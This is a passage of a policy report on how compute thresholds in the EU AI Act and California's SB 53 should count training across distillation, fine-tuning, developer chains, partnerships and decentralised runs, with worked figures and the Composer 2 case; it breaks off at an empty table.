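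Two odd results follow. If the developer started the student from some of the teacher's weights, the Commission would count the teacher's compute, and the total would jump from 3.5 × 10^25 to 2.35 × 10^26 FLOP, even though the student might be no more capable. A developer can also lower its count by publishing its data. A student trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP on private data that took 3 × 10^24 FLOP to generate has a total of 1.1 × 10^25, but if the developer makes the data public, the total falls to 8 × 10^24, which is below 10^25.

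Casper and colleagues would count the teacher as part of the project, and they call its omission the "distillation loophole". They cite DeepSeek-V3, whose widely quoted budget of $6 million excludes the compute used to train DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model that helped to teach it. If the developer paid to query another company's model as the teacher, they would have the developer estimate the compute used for its queries. In the example, the estimate would be about 3.5 × 10^25, the same as the Commission's figure for private data.

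*Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, takes a position between these. It would count the compute a teacher uses to produce soft labels, because this is part of the student's training, but not the compute used to generate synthetic data that could train other models too. It appears to leave out the teacher's own training in both cases. The distinction is weaker than it looks, because a developer can store soft labels and use them for several students, which is one of the cases that Busbridge and colleagues model. Under the study's approach, developers would also not need detailed tracking of items that together make up less than 20 per cent of the total. Data generation is 14 per cent here, so it would fall below that limit.

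### Are there good reasons to leave the teacher out?

The Commission says it excludes public synthetic data because a developer may be unable to tell it from other public data. This reason is convincing, since AI-written text is all over the web and nobody could trace each page to the model that wrote it and add up that model's training compute. But this reason does not apply to a developer's own teacher model, whose training compute the developer knows.

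A teacher's full 2 × 10^26 can count toward each of its students, even if it has many. The threshold classifies one model at a time, so it doesn't matter that the same compute is counted repeatedly across models. Nobody objects to counting a shared base model's compute once for each model built on it. Dividing the teacher's compute among its students would be worse, because whether a student was covered would depend on how many others there were. With three students like the one in the example, each would have a total of 1.02 × 10^26 and be covered, but adding a fourth would lower each total to 8.5 × 10^25 and none would be covered.

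The better reason is that one can infer little about a small student from its teacher's compute. A developer could use the same teacher and 10^22 FLOP to train a model that runs on a phone, and the full count would put that model above 2 × 10^26 FLOP. Pistillo and Villalobos's other proposal, to cover every student whose teacher is above the threshold, has the same problem. In late 2024 they thought this proposal would affect few developers, but they also noted that distillation is cheap and that a team of six had built Orca. Many more teachers are above the thresholds now.

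A teacher model's compute is hard to count when the teacher belongs to another developer. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* lists training on data from richer companies' models as one way that developers with less compute can compete. Those developers usually don't know how much compute the teacher took, and one that used the outputs without permission has little reason to report it.

These reasons support leaving out public data and other companies' teachers, but not a developer's own private teacher, where the compute figure is available and the incentive to hide it is strongest. The sensible rule is to count that teacher's compute unless the developer shows that the student is much weaker. The phone model would pass that test easily. A law could also put the duties on the developer or on a family of related models, an option that Casper and colleagues raise but do not develop.

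### Does a capability test have to cover the rest?

A teacher model's compute probably does carry over to a student model trained by another company. No available compute figure reflects what the student learned, so a regulator has to look at what the student can do. Epoch AI recommends combining compute counts with benchmarks and expert testing for similar reasons.

Erben and colleagues suggest choosing which models to test by comparing their benchmark scores with their declared compute. Compute roughly predicts performance, so a regulator can investigate models that score unusually high for the compute declared. A distilled model should often stand out, but so will a model with better data or a more efficient design, so a high score alone does not prove that the developer left something out of its declaration.

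The tests must also cover a wide range of tasks, because a regulator that relied on one benchmark could mistake a narrow gain for general ability. Erben and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model with 1.3 billion weights improved from 45 to 68 per cent on a set of school mathematics problems after further training on synthetic data, which used about 2 per cent as much compute as its original training. They caution that small models still seem to lack the flexible reasoning of larger ones.

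The European Commission could designate the model based on the results, but California has no equivalent power. If the student in the example were distilled from another company's teacher, its 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP would keep it outside SB 53, however well it performed.

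## How much further training should make a model new?

When compute is counted across a model's whole lineage, every version anyone makes from an open-weight model above a threshold is above it too. The bank's light adaptation is an example under the cumulative reading of California's SB 53. Minimum-addition rules avoid this by ignoring further training below a set size or a set share of the original compute. Legislators and researchers have put the minimum at 15 per cent, 25 per cent, a third, or a fixed 3 × 10^25 FLOP.

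### How many models descend from an open one

In August 2026 Hugging Face, which runs the best-known website for sharing open models, published a count of the models developers build from them. Constellation Research, which quotes the report, counts 151,448 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen family and 82,506 from Google's models. Developers added 180 to 210 Qwen derivatives a day in the first seven months of the year. That is more each day than the 165 models worldwide that researchers expect to exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028.

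The counts depend heavily on what qualifies as a derivative. Alibaba claims more than 300,000 for Qwen, according to Fortune (2026). Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem* gives over 113,000 models built on Qwen by mid-2025, but over 200,000 that carry a Qwen label. Most of the derivatives probably start from small versions of Qwen that are far below any legal threshold. The figures therefore show how many models a regulator would have to deal with if a popular open model crossed a threshold, not how many a full lineage count would cover today.

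Most derivatives involve very little training. An undated table on Hugging Face lists a slightly lower total of 134,553 derivatives for Qwen. Of these, 94,320 are adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that a developer trains while leaving the base model unchanged. Another 28,908 are fine-tuned models, and 9,564 are copies stored in a less precise format, which takes no training. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that some fine-tuning uses less than 0.01 per cent of the compute used in pre-training.

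### What a small addition can do

The makers of these models are also badly placed to carry out a leading developer's duties. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) point out in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* that a company modifying someone else's model may know little about how the original was made. If it works through the original developer's online interface, it may not be able to fix a problem it finds. They think directly regulating everyone who modifies a model would be hard to administer and could stifle innovation.

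Small additions to a model can matter a great deal. In 2023, Tom Davidson and colleagues estimated how much extra training compute would match the benchmark gain from each of several inexpensive techniques. Williams and colleagues report that most of the techniques gave gains equivalent to more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and many to more than a twentyfold increase. Some, such as better prompts, don't change the weights. Researchers have also removed the safety training from open models at low cost while keeping most of their abilities, and fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's safeguards by accident.

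Any compute threshold low enough to catch changes that take so little compute would also cover the 94,320 adapters. Williams and colleagues would rely mainly on the original developer, who could have to build in safeguards and limit some modifications. They would add duties for modifiers only where modifiers can still raise the risk to an unacceptable level. This approach seems right, although it is of limited use once the weights are public. A minimum-addition rule would then be needed only to identify cases where a second developer has trained a model so much that the first developer's tests no longer describe it.

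### Where the 15 per cent comes from

Pistillo and Villalobos proposed that fine-tuning should count towards a compute threshold only when it exceeds 15 per cent of the compute used to train the original model. Their derivation starts from test loss, which is a model's prediction error on text it has not seen. They take a scaling law from the *Chinchilla* paper, a 2022 study of how loss changes with compute, in which loss falls as compute to the power 0.15:

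L_2 ÷ L_1 = (C_2 ÷ C_1)^(−0.15)

L_1 and C_1 are the loss and compute before the further training, and L_2 and C_2 are the loss and total compute after it. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate from the paper's data that loss has a standard deviation of about 1 per cent. To be 95 per cent sure that a model has really improved, they ask for a fall of two standard deviations, or 2 per cent, so that L_2 ÷ L_1 is 0.98. Solving for compute gives

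C_2 ÷ C_1 = 0.98^(−1/0.15) = 1.144

A developer therefore needs 14.4 per cent more compute for an improvement that anyone could detect, and they round this up to 15.

The arithmetic is correct, but the result relies on assumptions that may not hold. If both losses are noisy measurements, the difference between them has a standard deviation of about 1.4 per cent, not 1. Being 95 per cent sure would then take a fall of about 2.8 per cent, which requires 21 per cent more compute by the same formula. The *Chinchilla* curve also describes models whose size was chosen to suit their compute. A second developer usually cannot change the number of weights, so 15 per cent more training probably lowers the loss by less than 2 per cent.

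A more basic problem is that a detectable improvement need not be important. A more precise test would have a smaller standard deviation and so lower the threshold, even though the models would be no more dangerous. The derivation gives a lower bound on the threshold, since it would be odd to call a model new when nobody could tell it from the old one.

Pistillo and Villalobos also write that with a 15 per cent line, models developed with 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP would fall within the American threshold of 10^26. This doesn't follow from their rule, because adding 15 per cent to such a model gives only 1.7 × 10^25. A 15 per cent addition takes a model past 10^26 only if it started above 10^26 ÷ 1.15, or about 8.7 × 10^25. A model at 1.5 × 10^25 would need 8.5 × 10^25 more, which is 5.7 times its original compute. They probably confused the size of the model with the smallest addition that would count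 for a model exactly at the threshold, which is 15 per cent of 10^26, or 1.5 × 10^25.

They then argue that enforcement would be easy because fewer than ten developers had models above 1.5 × 10^25 at the time. The correct figure, 8.7 × 10^25, strengthens their argument because even fewer developers had models above it.

### Comparing the four lines

The same formula gives a rough comparison of the proposed thresholds, with the reservations just described. The table shows the smallest amount of additional training compute, in FLOP, that would cross each threshold for base models of three sizes.

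| Line | Base of 1.2 × 10^25 | Base of 10^26 | Base of 5 × 10^26 | Predicted fall in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 per cent | 1.8 × 10^24 | 1.5 × 10^25 | 7.5 × 10^25 | 2.1 per cent |
| 25 per cent | 3 × 10^24 | 2.5 × 10^25 | 1.25 × 10^26 | 3.3 per cent |
| One third | 4 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^26 | 4.2 per cent |
| Fixed 3 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^25 | 17, 3.9 and 0.9 per cent |

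The four thresholds served different purposes in their original texts, but each sets how much training makes a difference.

The choice among the three shares matters little. Compute for the leading models grows about fivefold a year, which is 15 per cent in about one month and a third in about two. An ordinary adapter would fall below all three. But the largest ordinary fine-tuning that Heim and Koessler knew of came to 14 per cent, so a threshold slightly above 15 per cent would leave more room for error.

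The choice between a share and a fixed amount matters more. California's vetoed SB 1047 set a fixed line of 3 × 10^25 FLOP, which legislators added after the bill's introduction in February 2024, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*. For a model of 10^26 FLOP, that is 30 per cent of the original compute, close to the European third. For a model of 5 × 10^26, it is 6 per cent, and the formula suggests that so little further training would not lower the loss detectably. For a model of 1.2 × 10^25, it is two and a half times the original compute. SB 1047 never applied its line to models that small, but a European rule that borrowed it would let a second developer more than triple such a model's training compute without becoming responsible.

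A share has the opposite fault, because it allows more further training as models grow. On a base of 5 × 10^26, a second developer could spend over $100 million at Heim and Koessler's optimistic prices and stay under a third. There is no reason to protect a developer with that budget as a small one. A law could use whichever is lower, a third of the original compute or 3 × 10^25. The share would then apply to base models below 9 × 10^25 and the fixed amount above that. This would be stricter on large models than the loss formula justifies, but the extra strictness would burden only developers who can spend about $21 million on one model's further training.

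### Composer 2 and the growth of later training

Every share in the table makes sense only if the original developer did most of the training, which is no longer always true. In March 2026 Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, released a coding model called Composer 2. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) reports that users spotted references to Kimi, a family of open models from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and pressed Cursor for an explanation. Cursor then confirmed that Composer 2 was built on Kimi K2.5. Lee Robinson, a vice-president at Cursor, said that only about a quarter of the compute behind the final model came from the base, and the rest from Cursor's own training.

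If that is accurate, Cursor added about three times the compute that went into the base, or nine times the European threshold. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* confirms that the next version starts from the same Kimi K2.5 checkpoint. Two accounts of the launch, Creeta's *Composer 2.5 hits near-frontier at 60 lower spend* and Handy AI's *Model Drop* (2026), put Cursor's share of the total compute at 85 per cent. That is 5.7 times the base, the same ratio that would take a model from 1.5 × 10^25 past 10^26. The figures are the company's own, and nobody outside has checked them. They may also include compute used to generate answers during reinforcement learning, which an ordinary pre-training count would leave out.

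Cursor has not published a total in FLOP, but it can be roughly estimated. Digital Applied (2026) reports that Moonshot trained Kimi K2, the predecessor of the base model K2.5, on 15.5 trillion tokens. About 32 billion of K2's weights are active for each token, so the shortcut formula gives 6 × (3.2 × 10^10) × (1.55 × 10^13), or about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. If K2.5 took the same amount, Cursor used about 9 × 10^24 FLOP and the total is about 1.2 × 10^25. K2.5 probably took more, because it is a later version, and that would raise both Cursor's share and the total.

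On this estimate, Composer 2's lineage total is above the European threshold, although each company's own compute is below it. Under the European rules, Cursor would be the provider and would have to count Moonshot's compute. Casper and colleagues would leave out the compute behind openly released models, so they would count only Cursor's 9 × 10^24. A fixed threshold of 3 × 10^25 for further training would not make Composer 2 a new model, even though Cursor did three-quarters of the training. Any of the thresholds set as a share would easily make it one.

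Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) compares Composer 2 with its base model on three tests, which helps show how much the extra training changed the model. It includes the base model's self-reported scores where they exist.

| Test | Kimi K2.5, tested by Cursor | Kimi K2.5, self-reported | Composer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench | 36.0 | none | 61.3 |
| Terminal-Bench | 47.3 | 50.8 | 61.7 |
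| SWE-bench Multilingual | 65.1 | 73.0 | 73.7 |

The gain is largest on CursorBench, which Cursor built from its own engineers' work and which most resembles what it trained the model to do. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a public test of bug fixing, the gain is between 0.7 and 8.6 points, depending on whose score for the base model is right. Three times the original compute therefore made the model much better at programming, but all three benchmarks test software work, so there is no evidence either way about its other abilities. A safety tester who had examined Kimi K2.5's hacking ability would still want to repeat the work on Composer 2, because hacking depends on programming skill.

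The case is harder to interpret because Cursor did two kinds of training and does not give the compute for each. It continued Kimi's pre-training on mostly code, then used large-scale reinforcement learning on coding tasks. In a smaller experiment on a 30-billion-weight Qwen model, Cursor varied the amount of continued pre-training and followed it each time with an identical reinforcement learning run. Checkpoints with lower loss after continued pre-training earned higher rewards in reinforcement learning. Loss is therefore still a useful guide to the value of further pre-training, as Pistillo and Villalobos assume, but part of that value appears only when reinforcement learning follows.

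A formula based on prediction error on ordinary text cannot measure the effect of reinforcement learning, because developers don't use reinforcement learning to lower that error. Pistillo and Villalobos want to count fine-tuning only when it creates new general abilities, and they cite studies in which it rarely altered a model's underlying ones. Some researchers similarly argue that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model to choose reliably among solutions it could already find. If so, a model that gets several attempts at a problem should gain little from the training, since it would probably have found the solution on one of them anyway. Cursor tested this during training and found that both the average score and the best score from several attempts kept improving, which suggests the training made some new solutions possible. This is one company's result on coding tasks, but it comes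 from a run much larger than the fine-tuning in the older studies.

The growth of reinforcement learning also weakens a threshold set as a share of the original model's compute, for a reason unrelated to capability. If a base model used 6 × 10^25 FLOP for pre-training and 4 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, a third of its total is 3.3 × 10^25. A second developer could add 2.5 × 10^25 of pre-training, 42 per cent of the original amount, and stay below the one-third threshold. By the loss formula, this would lower the error by about 5 per cent, a larger reduction than an older model with only pre-training would get from a third more compute.

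A law could compare each stage of training with the same stage of the original, but the original developer would have to disclose the compute for each stage separately, and developers could argue about where one stage ends. Comparing total compute is cruder but easier. The evidence from Composer 2 suggests that the new training's share of the original compute helps identify who has done substantial training but is a poor measure of capability. It doesn't suggest a better percentage for the threshold.

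### A chain of developers who each add a little

A threshold set as a share of earlier compute can also fail when several developers train a model in turn. Suppose A trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and releases the weights. Four independent developers then train it further, each starting from the previous one's checkpoint and adding just under a third. The result depends on whether the law measures that third against the compute of the latest model or of A's.

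| After developer | Total if measured against the latest model | Total if measured against A's model |
|---|---|---|
| A | 9 × 10^24 | 9 × 10^24 |
| 1 | 1.2 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 1.6 × 10^25 | 1.5 × 10^25 |
| 3 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 1.8 × 10^25 |
| 4 | 2.8 × 10^25 | 2.1 × 10^25 |

No developer crosses the one-third line in either column, although the final model's total training compute is between two and three times the European threshold. If each modification is measured against the latest model, the total after n developers is 9 × 10^24 × (4/3)^n, and the ninth developer would take it past 10^26. If each is measured against A's model, the total is 9 × 10^24 × (1 + n/3), and it would take 31 developers to pass 10^26. A 15 per cent line would slow the growth, but four developers would still reach 1.6 × 10^25 when measured against the latest model. The European guidelines compare a modification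 with the original model, which in a chain could mean either A's model or the latest one.

Open models make such chains easy to form, and no developer in one needs to intend to avoid the law. It's unclear how often developers would do this, though. At Heim and Koessler's prices, the four developers would spend about $2 million to $5 million each, and a company with that budget may prefer to start from a well-known base. For Composer 2.5, Cursor went back to Kimi K2.5 instead of continuing from Composer 2, so the compute from the Composer 2 run isn't part of the later model's lineage.

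The obvious remedy is to add up all the further training since A's model, whoever did it, and compare the sum with a third of A's compute. Pistillo and Villalobos suggest something similar when they apply their 15 per cent threshold to fine-tuning "in one instance or in the aggregate", though they don't discuss a series of different developers. Developer 1 would still be under the one-third threshold. Developer 2 would bring the sum to just under 6 × 10^24, two-thirds of A's compute, and would be responsible for the model.

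This closes the gap but assigns the duties oddly. Developer 2 has all of them, although developer 1 added the same amount and took the total past 10^25. Developer 2 could also get the duties after adding almost nothing. If developer 1 stopped at 2.995 × 10^24, a hobbyist who used another 10^22 to adapt the model would bring the sum above 3 × 10^24 and become responsible for a model of 1.2 × 10^25. So would everyone else who adapted it. If developer 1's model became popular, the rule would cover the many small modifiers that a minimum addition is meant to exempt.

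A minimum for each developer's own contribution would protect developers who add little. If adding less than 1 per cent to a model's training compute never made anyone responsible for the model, the rule would not cover most adapters and ordinary fine-tunes. It would take a chain of at least 29 such additions to increase the total by a third, which is too many to be a practical way around the law.

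That still leaves developer 1, whose addition took the model across the threshold. A condition that the European Commission dropped from its draft would cover this case, because it made a modifier responsible if its training brought the total above 10^25. A law could combine this condition with the running sum and restart the sum whenever somebody takes on the duties. In the first column of the table, developer 1 would then be responsible for the model at 1.2 × 10^25. Developer 2 would add just under a third to that and have no duties. Developer 3 would bring the additions since developer 1's model well above a third and would be responsible for the model at 2.1 × 10^25. Developer 4 would add less than a third to that and have no duties. Two of the four would have duties, and the final model would have at most a third more training than the last version that somebody had to assess.

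## Can partners stay under a threshold by dividing the training among them?

If ten companies each supply 2 × 10^25 FLOP to a single training run, the run uses 2 × 10^26 FLOP, twice California's threshold. But each company has supplied only a fifth of the threshold amount, so none of them has any duties if compute is counted strictly per company.

Under California's SB 53, sharing a training run differs from a handoff. When B continued A's model, B could argue that A's compute did not count towards the final model. Ten companies sharing one original run cannot argue this, so the result is plainly a frontier model, and the only question is whether anyone is its frontier developer. In the EU, the threshold applies to the model's cumulative compute, so sharing the work does not lower the total. Each company's 2 × 10^25 is already above the European threshold, so a better test of the European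 rules is to divide every number by ten, which gives ten shares of 2 × 10^24 and a total of 2 × 10^25.

### Companies in one group

If the ten are subsidiaries of one parent, per-actor accounting gives 2 × 10^25 for each, unless the law treats the group as one person. SB 53 counts affiliates only in its revenue test. A legislature could fix this with one sentence requiring the compute of all companies under common control to be added together.

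Other fields of law already do something similar. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose regulating companies by their annual AI spending instead of models by their compute. To answer the objection that a developer could split its spending among several entities, they point to four legal techniques. Courts can "pierce the veil" and hold owners liable for their company's debts. In bankruptcy, courts can pool the assets and debts of related companies (substantive consolidation). Under labour law's integrated enterprise test, nominally separate companies can count as one employer. Bank regulators ask whether companies are under common control.

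Ball and Ramakrishnan also think that evasion would be obvious, because so few companies can credibly claim to be at the frontier. That is persuasive for their own trigger, which they illustrate with spending of $1 billion a year, but less so for a compute threshold of 10^26 operations. At Heim and Koessler's optimistic prices, each share in the example costs about $14 million, which many more companies can afford. The spending trigger would not apply to the ten partners either, since together they would spend about $140 million.

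All four techniques depend on ownership, control or closely integrated operations. They would make ten subsidiaries count as one developer, but they help little when the ten companies are unrelated.

### A formal partnership

Ten independent companies that sign an agreement to train a model together are still separate legal persons, so per-actor accounting again assigns 2 × 10^25 FLOP to each. Casper and colleagues define "developer" so that it can include several legal entities in formal partnership, and they also count the compute that partners supply. Under their approach, the ten companies are one developer that used 2 × 10^26 FLOP. Illinois would probably reach the same result, because its definition of a person includes joint ventures.

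This gives the right total but does not settle which of the ten must write the safety framework or report an incident. The European Commission gives more guidance on that question. When a consortium has a model developed for it and places the model on the market, the Commission usually treats the coordinator as the provider, but it decides case by case and may sometimes treat the consortium itself as the provider.

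The regulator then has one organisation to deal with, but the partners could set up a small body to act as coordinator. Because the maximum fine depends partly on turnover, a coordinator with no sales would face at most €15 million, however large its members were, and might be unable to pay even that. A statute could avoid this by making every partner liable for the coordinator's duties.

The Commission's example also assumes that the consortium releases the model. If the ten companies instead each sold a copy under their own name, Article 3(3) of the AI Act would seem to make each of them the provider of a model with the full compute total, so they would duplicate work without lowering anyone's count. Keeping the model in-house would not help them much, because the Commission considers a model to be on the market if a company uses it in internal processes that are essential to a product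 or service for others.

### A paid contractor

A single client could pay the ten companies to train the model. The per-actor count then depends on who counts as the user of the compute. If the user is whoever ordered the work, the client has used 2 × 10^26 operations. If the user is whoever runs the chips, each contractor has used 2 × 10^25 and the client has used none. The second reading cannot be right, because a developer that rents all its chips from a cloud provider would also have used none.

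The Commission attributes a contractor's work to the client under its rule on work done on a provider's behalf, and Casper and colleagues do so by counting whatever a developer buys or outsources. Casper and colleagues would also set separate thresholds for cost and compute, and crossing either would trigger duties. One of their reasons is that auditors can check what a developer paid an outside supplier even when the developer doesn't know how many operations the supplier performed.

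A client could try to disguise commissioned training as a purchase. Suppose the ten companies each train a branch of a shared base model on their own account, and the client buys all ten branches and averages the weights. Casper and colleagues would still count the compute used to train the purchased models. The Commission would also count it towards the merged model's total, but the client might not count as the provider, because averaging takes almost no compute. The Commission could close this gap by treating an advance commitment to buy as evidence that the companies were working for the client.

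### An open release that another firm continues

The ten companies could also work in turn. The first trains a model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP and publishes the weights, the second downloads them and trains them further with another 2 × 10^25 FLOP, and so on. Per-actor accounting attributes 2 × 10^25 FLOP to each company.

Casper and colleagues' proposal would do no better unless the companies had a formal agreement, which would make them one developer. It exempts open resources, except those the same developer released in roughly the past six months. Without an agreement, each of the ten companies could therefore exclude the compute used for the previous company's release.

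The six-month limit also lets a single company divide its own training over time. It could train a model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP, publish the weights, wait a little over six months, and add another 9 × 10^25. The final model would have used 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP, but only 9 × 10^25 would count unless the regulator treated the two runs as one project. Under strict per-actor accounting, both runs would count because the same company did them. The delay would put the company at a disadvantage, since frontier training compute more than doubles in six months and publishing the weights would give competitors half of its work.

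In the EU version of the example, each company contributes the same amount of compute, and the total passes 10^25 during the sixth company's run. If the Commission compares each addition with the latest model, the second company doubles the compute and the third adds half as much again, so both become providers. The fourth adds exactly a third, but the test requires more than a third, and later companies add smaller fractions. Neither the sixth company, which adds a fifth, nor any later one then has to notify the Commission. If the Commission instead compares each addition with the first company's model, every later company is a provider and the sixth must notify. A rule that binds whoever takes the total past the threshold, like the one in the Commission's April 2025 draft, would apply to the sixth company on either reading.

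### A run that anyone can join

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes a large company training across several of its sites from a community training a model over the internet with no central point of control. The first case causes no difficulty because one legal person does all the training. In the second, hundreds of people may supply compute, and counting it separately for each person gives each of them a tiny share.

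The community runs so far have had more central control than that description suggests. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes training a model with 72 billion weights. Anyone with at least eight Nvidia B200 chips could join without approval, and a scheme on the Bittensor blockchain rewarded participants. But a validator tested how much each participant's update reduced the model's error and chose which updates to use in each round. The project's researchers, mostly at Covenant AI, chose the model's design and data and adjusted the training when progress slowed.

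*Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes Pluralis-8B, a training run organised by the company Pluralis Research. It used 330 contributors' machines, mostly with consumer graphics chips, over 40 days. Each machine held only one slice of the model, and *Agora* stresses that no single party ever has all the weights. However, a gatekeeper program admitted each machine and assigned it to a slice, and services hosted by Pluralis saved the checkpoints.

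A law could therefore bind the organiser by treating it as the user of all the compute it directs. In the example, an organiser that owned no chips would count as having used 2 × 10^26 FLOP. The Commission's rule that a consortium's coordinator is usually the provider is similar, while Casper and colleagues leave crowdsourced training to later standards. Control over the weights, which the Commission uses to help decide who modified a model, would be a poorer test. It would identify none of the contributors to Pluralis-8B, although Pluralis could presumably assemble the full model from the checkpoints it hosts.

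Future runs may not have an organiser. According to Avraham and colleagues, the training programs can work without the gatekeeper, which mainly makes coordination and trust easier. Somebody could publish the software with a fixed recipe and take no further part. The regulator would then have to look to whoever released the finished model or built a product on it.

### How large the open runs have been

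These runs are still far below the thresholds. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) puts the largest of them between 6 × 10^22 and 6 × 10^23 FLOP, about a thousandth of the compute used to train Grok 4. In the table, the figure for INTELLECT-1 is Epoch AI's, and the others are calculated with the shortcut 6 × P × D.

| Run | Weights | Training tokens | Compute (FLOP) | How many times larger 10^25 is | How many times larger 10^26 is |
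|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | 170 | 1,700 |
| Consilience 40B | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 | 35 | 350 |
| Covenant-72B (March 2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | 21 | 210 |
| Pluralis-8B (July 2026) | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10^22 | 390 | 3,900 |

Prime Intellect, the company behind INTELLECT-1, has also done reinforcement learning over the internet. For INTELLECT-2, more than 800 machines generated worked answers that the company used to train an existing model with 32 billion weights. For its next and larger project, INTELLECT-3, the company went back to training in one place.

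Covenant-72B does exceed one EU threshold, the 10^23 FLOP above which the Commission generally considers a language model to be general-purpose. If the model is on the EU market, Covenant AI, as the coordinator, is most likely the party that should already have a copyright policy and a summary of the training data.

Epoch AI finds that the compute of these projects has grown about twentyfold a year since 2020. At that rate, it would rise from Covenant-72B's level to 10^25 in spring 2027 and 10^26 around the end of that year. But the 2026 runs do not yet show such growth. Covenant-72B falls within the range Epoch AI gave in December 2025, and Pluralis-8B is smaller than any earlier run in the table.

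Epoch AI expects the technical obstacles to decentralised training to be manageable, and mainly doubts whether organisers can attract enough chips. A network that matched the peak of folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, could perform about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. That is twice the European threshold and a fifth of the Californian one. A network with as much hardware investment as Bitcoin could reach 3 × 10^27 FLOP. Epoch AI thinks it unlikely that decentralised projects will catch up with the frontier this decade, but they don't need to catch up to pass a fixed threshold.

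### Cooperation with no agreement to prove

Each of these repairs depends on finding a link between the companies, such as a common owner, a contract or an organiser. Ten companies could divide the training without any such link, and without payment or joint management. Each could publish its weights, along with the data plan and other files that make it easy to resume training, expecting another company to continue.

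Casper and colleagues acknowledge that their definition prevents companies from splitting training through open checkpoints only when there is a formal agreement. The Commission's phrase "on behalf of the provider" also requires some relationship between the companies. Illinois law refers to a "group of persons acting in concert", which might cover an unwritten understanding, but the state would have to infer that understanding from conduct. For instance, the state might show that one company had reserved chips for the next stage of training before the previous company published its weights.

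That evidence would often have an innocent explanation, because open-model developers normally build on other people's releases. From outside, Cursor's Composer 2 looks like a relay between two companies. By the earlier rough estimate, its lineage total is about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, and each company's own share is below 10^25. There is no sign that either company had the European threshold in mind.

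A law that requires proof of an agreement will therefore miss some evasion, but one that infers agreements too readily will penalise ordinary reuse. Cumulative-lineage accounting avoids this problem because the total does not depend on why the second company continued training the first one's model. In the example, the total is 2 × 10^26 whether or not the ten had a plan. However, small, innocent additions also count unless the law sets a minimum.

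*Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) compares split training to "transaction structuring", in which people break up large payments to avoid reporting rules aimed at money laundering. This is the literature's main comparison from outside AI, and it suits one developer that spreads a run across several cloud accounts. It fits partners poorly, because when ten companies each train on their own account, none of them had a single large transaction to break up.

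### What division costs the partners

There appears to be no documented case of companies deliberately dividing a training run to stay below a threshold, and division among partners is not one of the four loopholes that Pistillo and Villalobos examine. The absence of cases is weak evidence that nobody will try it, because a quiet agreement between companies would be hard to document and the American thresholds are new. California's law has applied only since January 2026, and New York's takes effect in January 2027, according to *Beyond FLOPs* (Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, 2026).

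The time required is better evidence that partners will rarely divide training this way. If ten companies train a model in turn, each using 2 × 10^25 FLOP on 10,000 H100 chips at half their peak speed, each turn takes about 47 days and the whole run takes more than 15 months. One company with ten times as many chips would finish the run in about 47 days. At its usual growth rate of fivefold a year, the compute used to train frontier models would increase about eightfold while the ten companies took their turns.

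Training at the same time is faster but wastes compute if the companies can only exchange updates occasionally. Epoch AI reports that going from one group of chips to eight, each training for long stretches between averages, has the same effect as cutting the compute by a factor of 1.5. On the same trend, the factor for ten groups would be about 1.6, so their 2 × 10^26 FLOP would produce a model about as good as one trained in one place with 1.3 × 10^26, which is still above California's threshold. The training run for Pluralis-8B, which used home internet connections, processed 63 per cent as many tokens per unit of compute as a centralised system. Companies with fast links between their data centres should lose less.

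Partners can also drop out. Lidin and colleagues had to extend Covenant-72B's training schedule because fewer participants than expected turned up.

Losing control of the weights is probably the largest drawback for commercial developers. Every participant in Covenant-72B held a full copy of the model. That did no harm because the project published the weights anyway, but ten competitors who trained this way could each leave with the model and sell it or train it further. If they split the model into slices, as Pluralis did, none of them could use it without the others. If they instead took turns training it and openly released the weights after each turn, anyone could use it.

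Secrecy is difficult too, because an employee of any of the ten companies could reveal the plan. SB 53 may not protect that employee, however, because its whistleblower rules cover the staff of frontier developers, and the plan works only if none of the ten companies is a frontier developer.

In return, the companies would avoid SB 53's reports and, for the largest of them, its safety framework. These duties are modest compared with a $140 million training run, so a company that wants to sell a closed model has little reason to give up exclusive control of it to avoid them. Dividing the training makes more sense for groups that already plan to publish the weights, since they lose nothing by sharing them.

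## How can a model's compute history be established?

Calculating the total compute used across a model's lineage requires figures that the last developer may not have. A model's weights don't record how many operations were used to train them, so if developer B downloads developer A's checkpoint, B can only get A's compute figure from A or estimate it. If B hides where its model came from, a regulator may not know whose compute to ask about.

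### What a compute record would contain

Casper and colleagues propose that developers write an itemised report that an auditor could check, much as companies file financial accounts. For each activity in data preparation, pre-training, fine-tuning or testing, the developer would describe the work and its purpose, and explain whether the work used open resources and whether it was done only to reduce risk. The developer would also justify any estimates, show the calculation, and give the final cost and compute.

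This report is meant for a regulator. The next developer needs less explanation but has to be able to identify each run, because anyone who later merges the model has to count shared runs only once. Under the European rules, the next developer also needs the original model's direct and cumulative totals. The table shows a possible record for the European example in which A used 9 × 10^24 FLOP and B added 2 × 10^24. The split of A's compute is invented.

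| Run | Developer | Starts from | Activity | Compute (FLOP) | Updated the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
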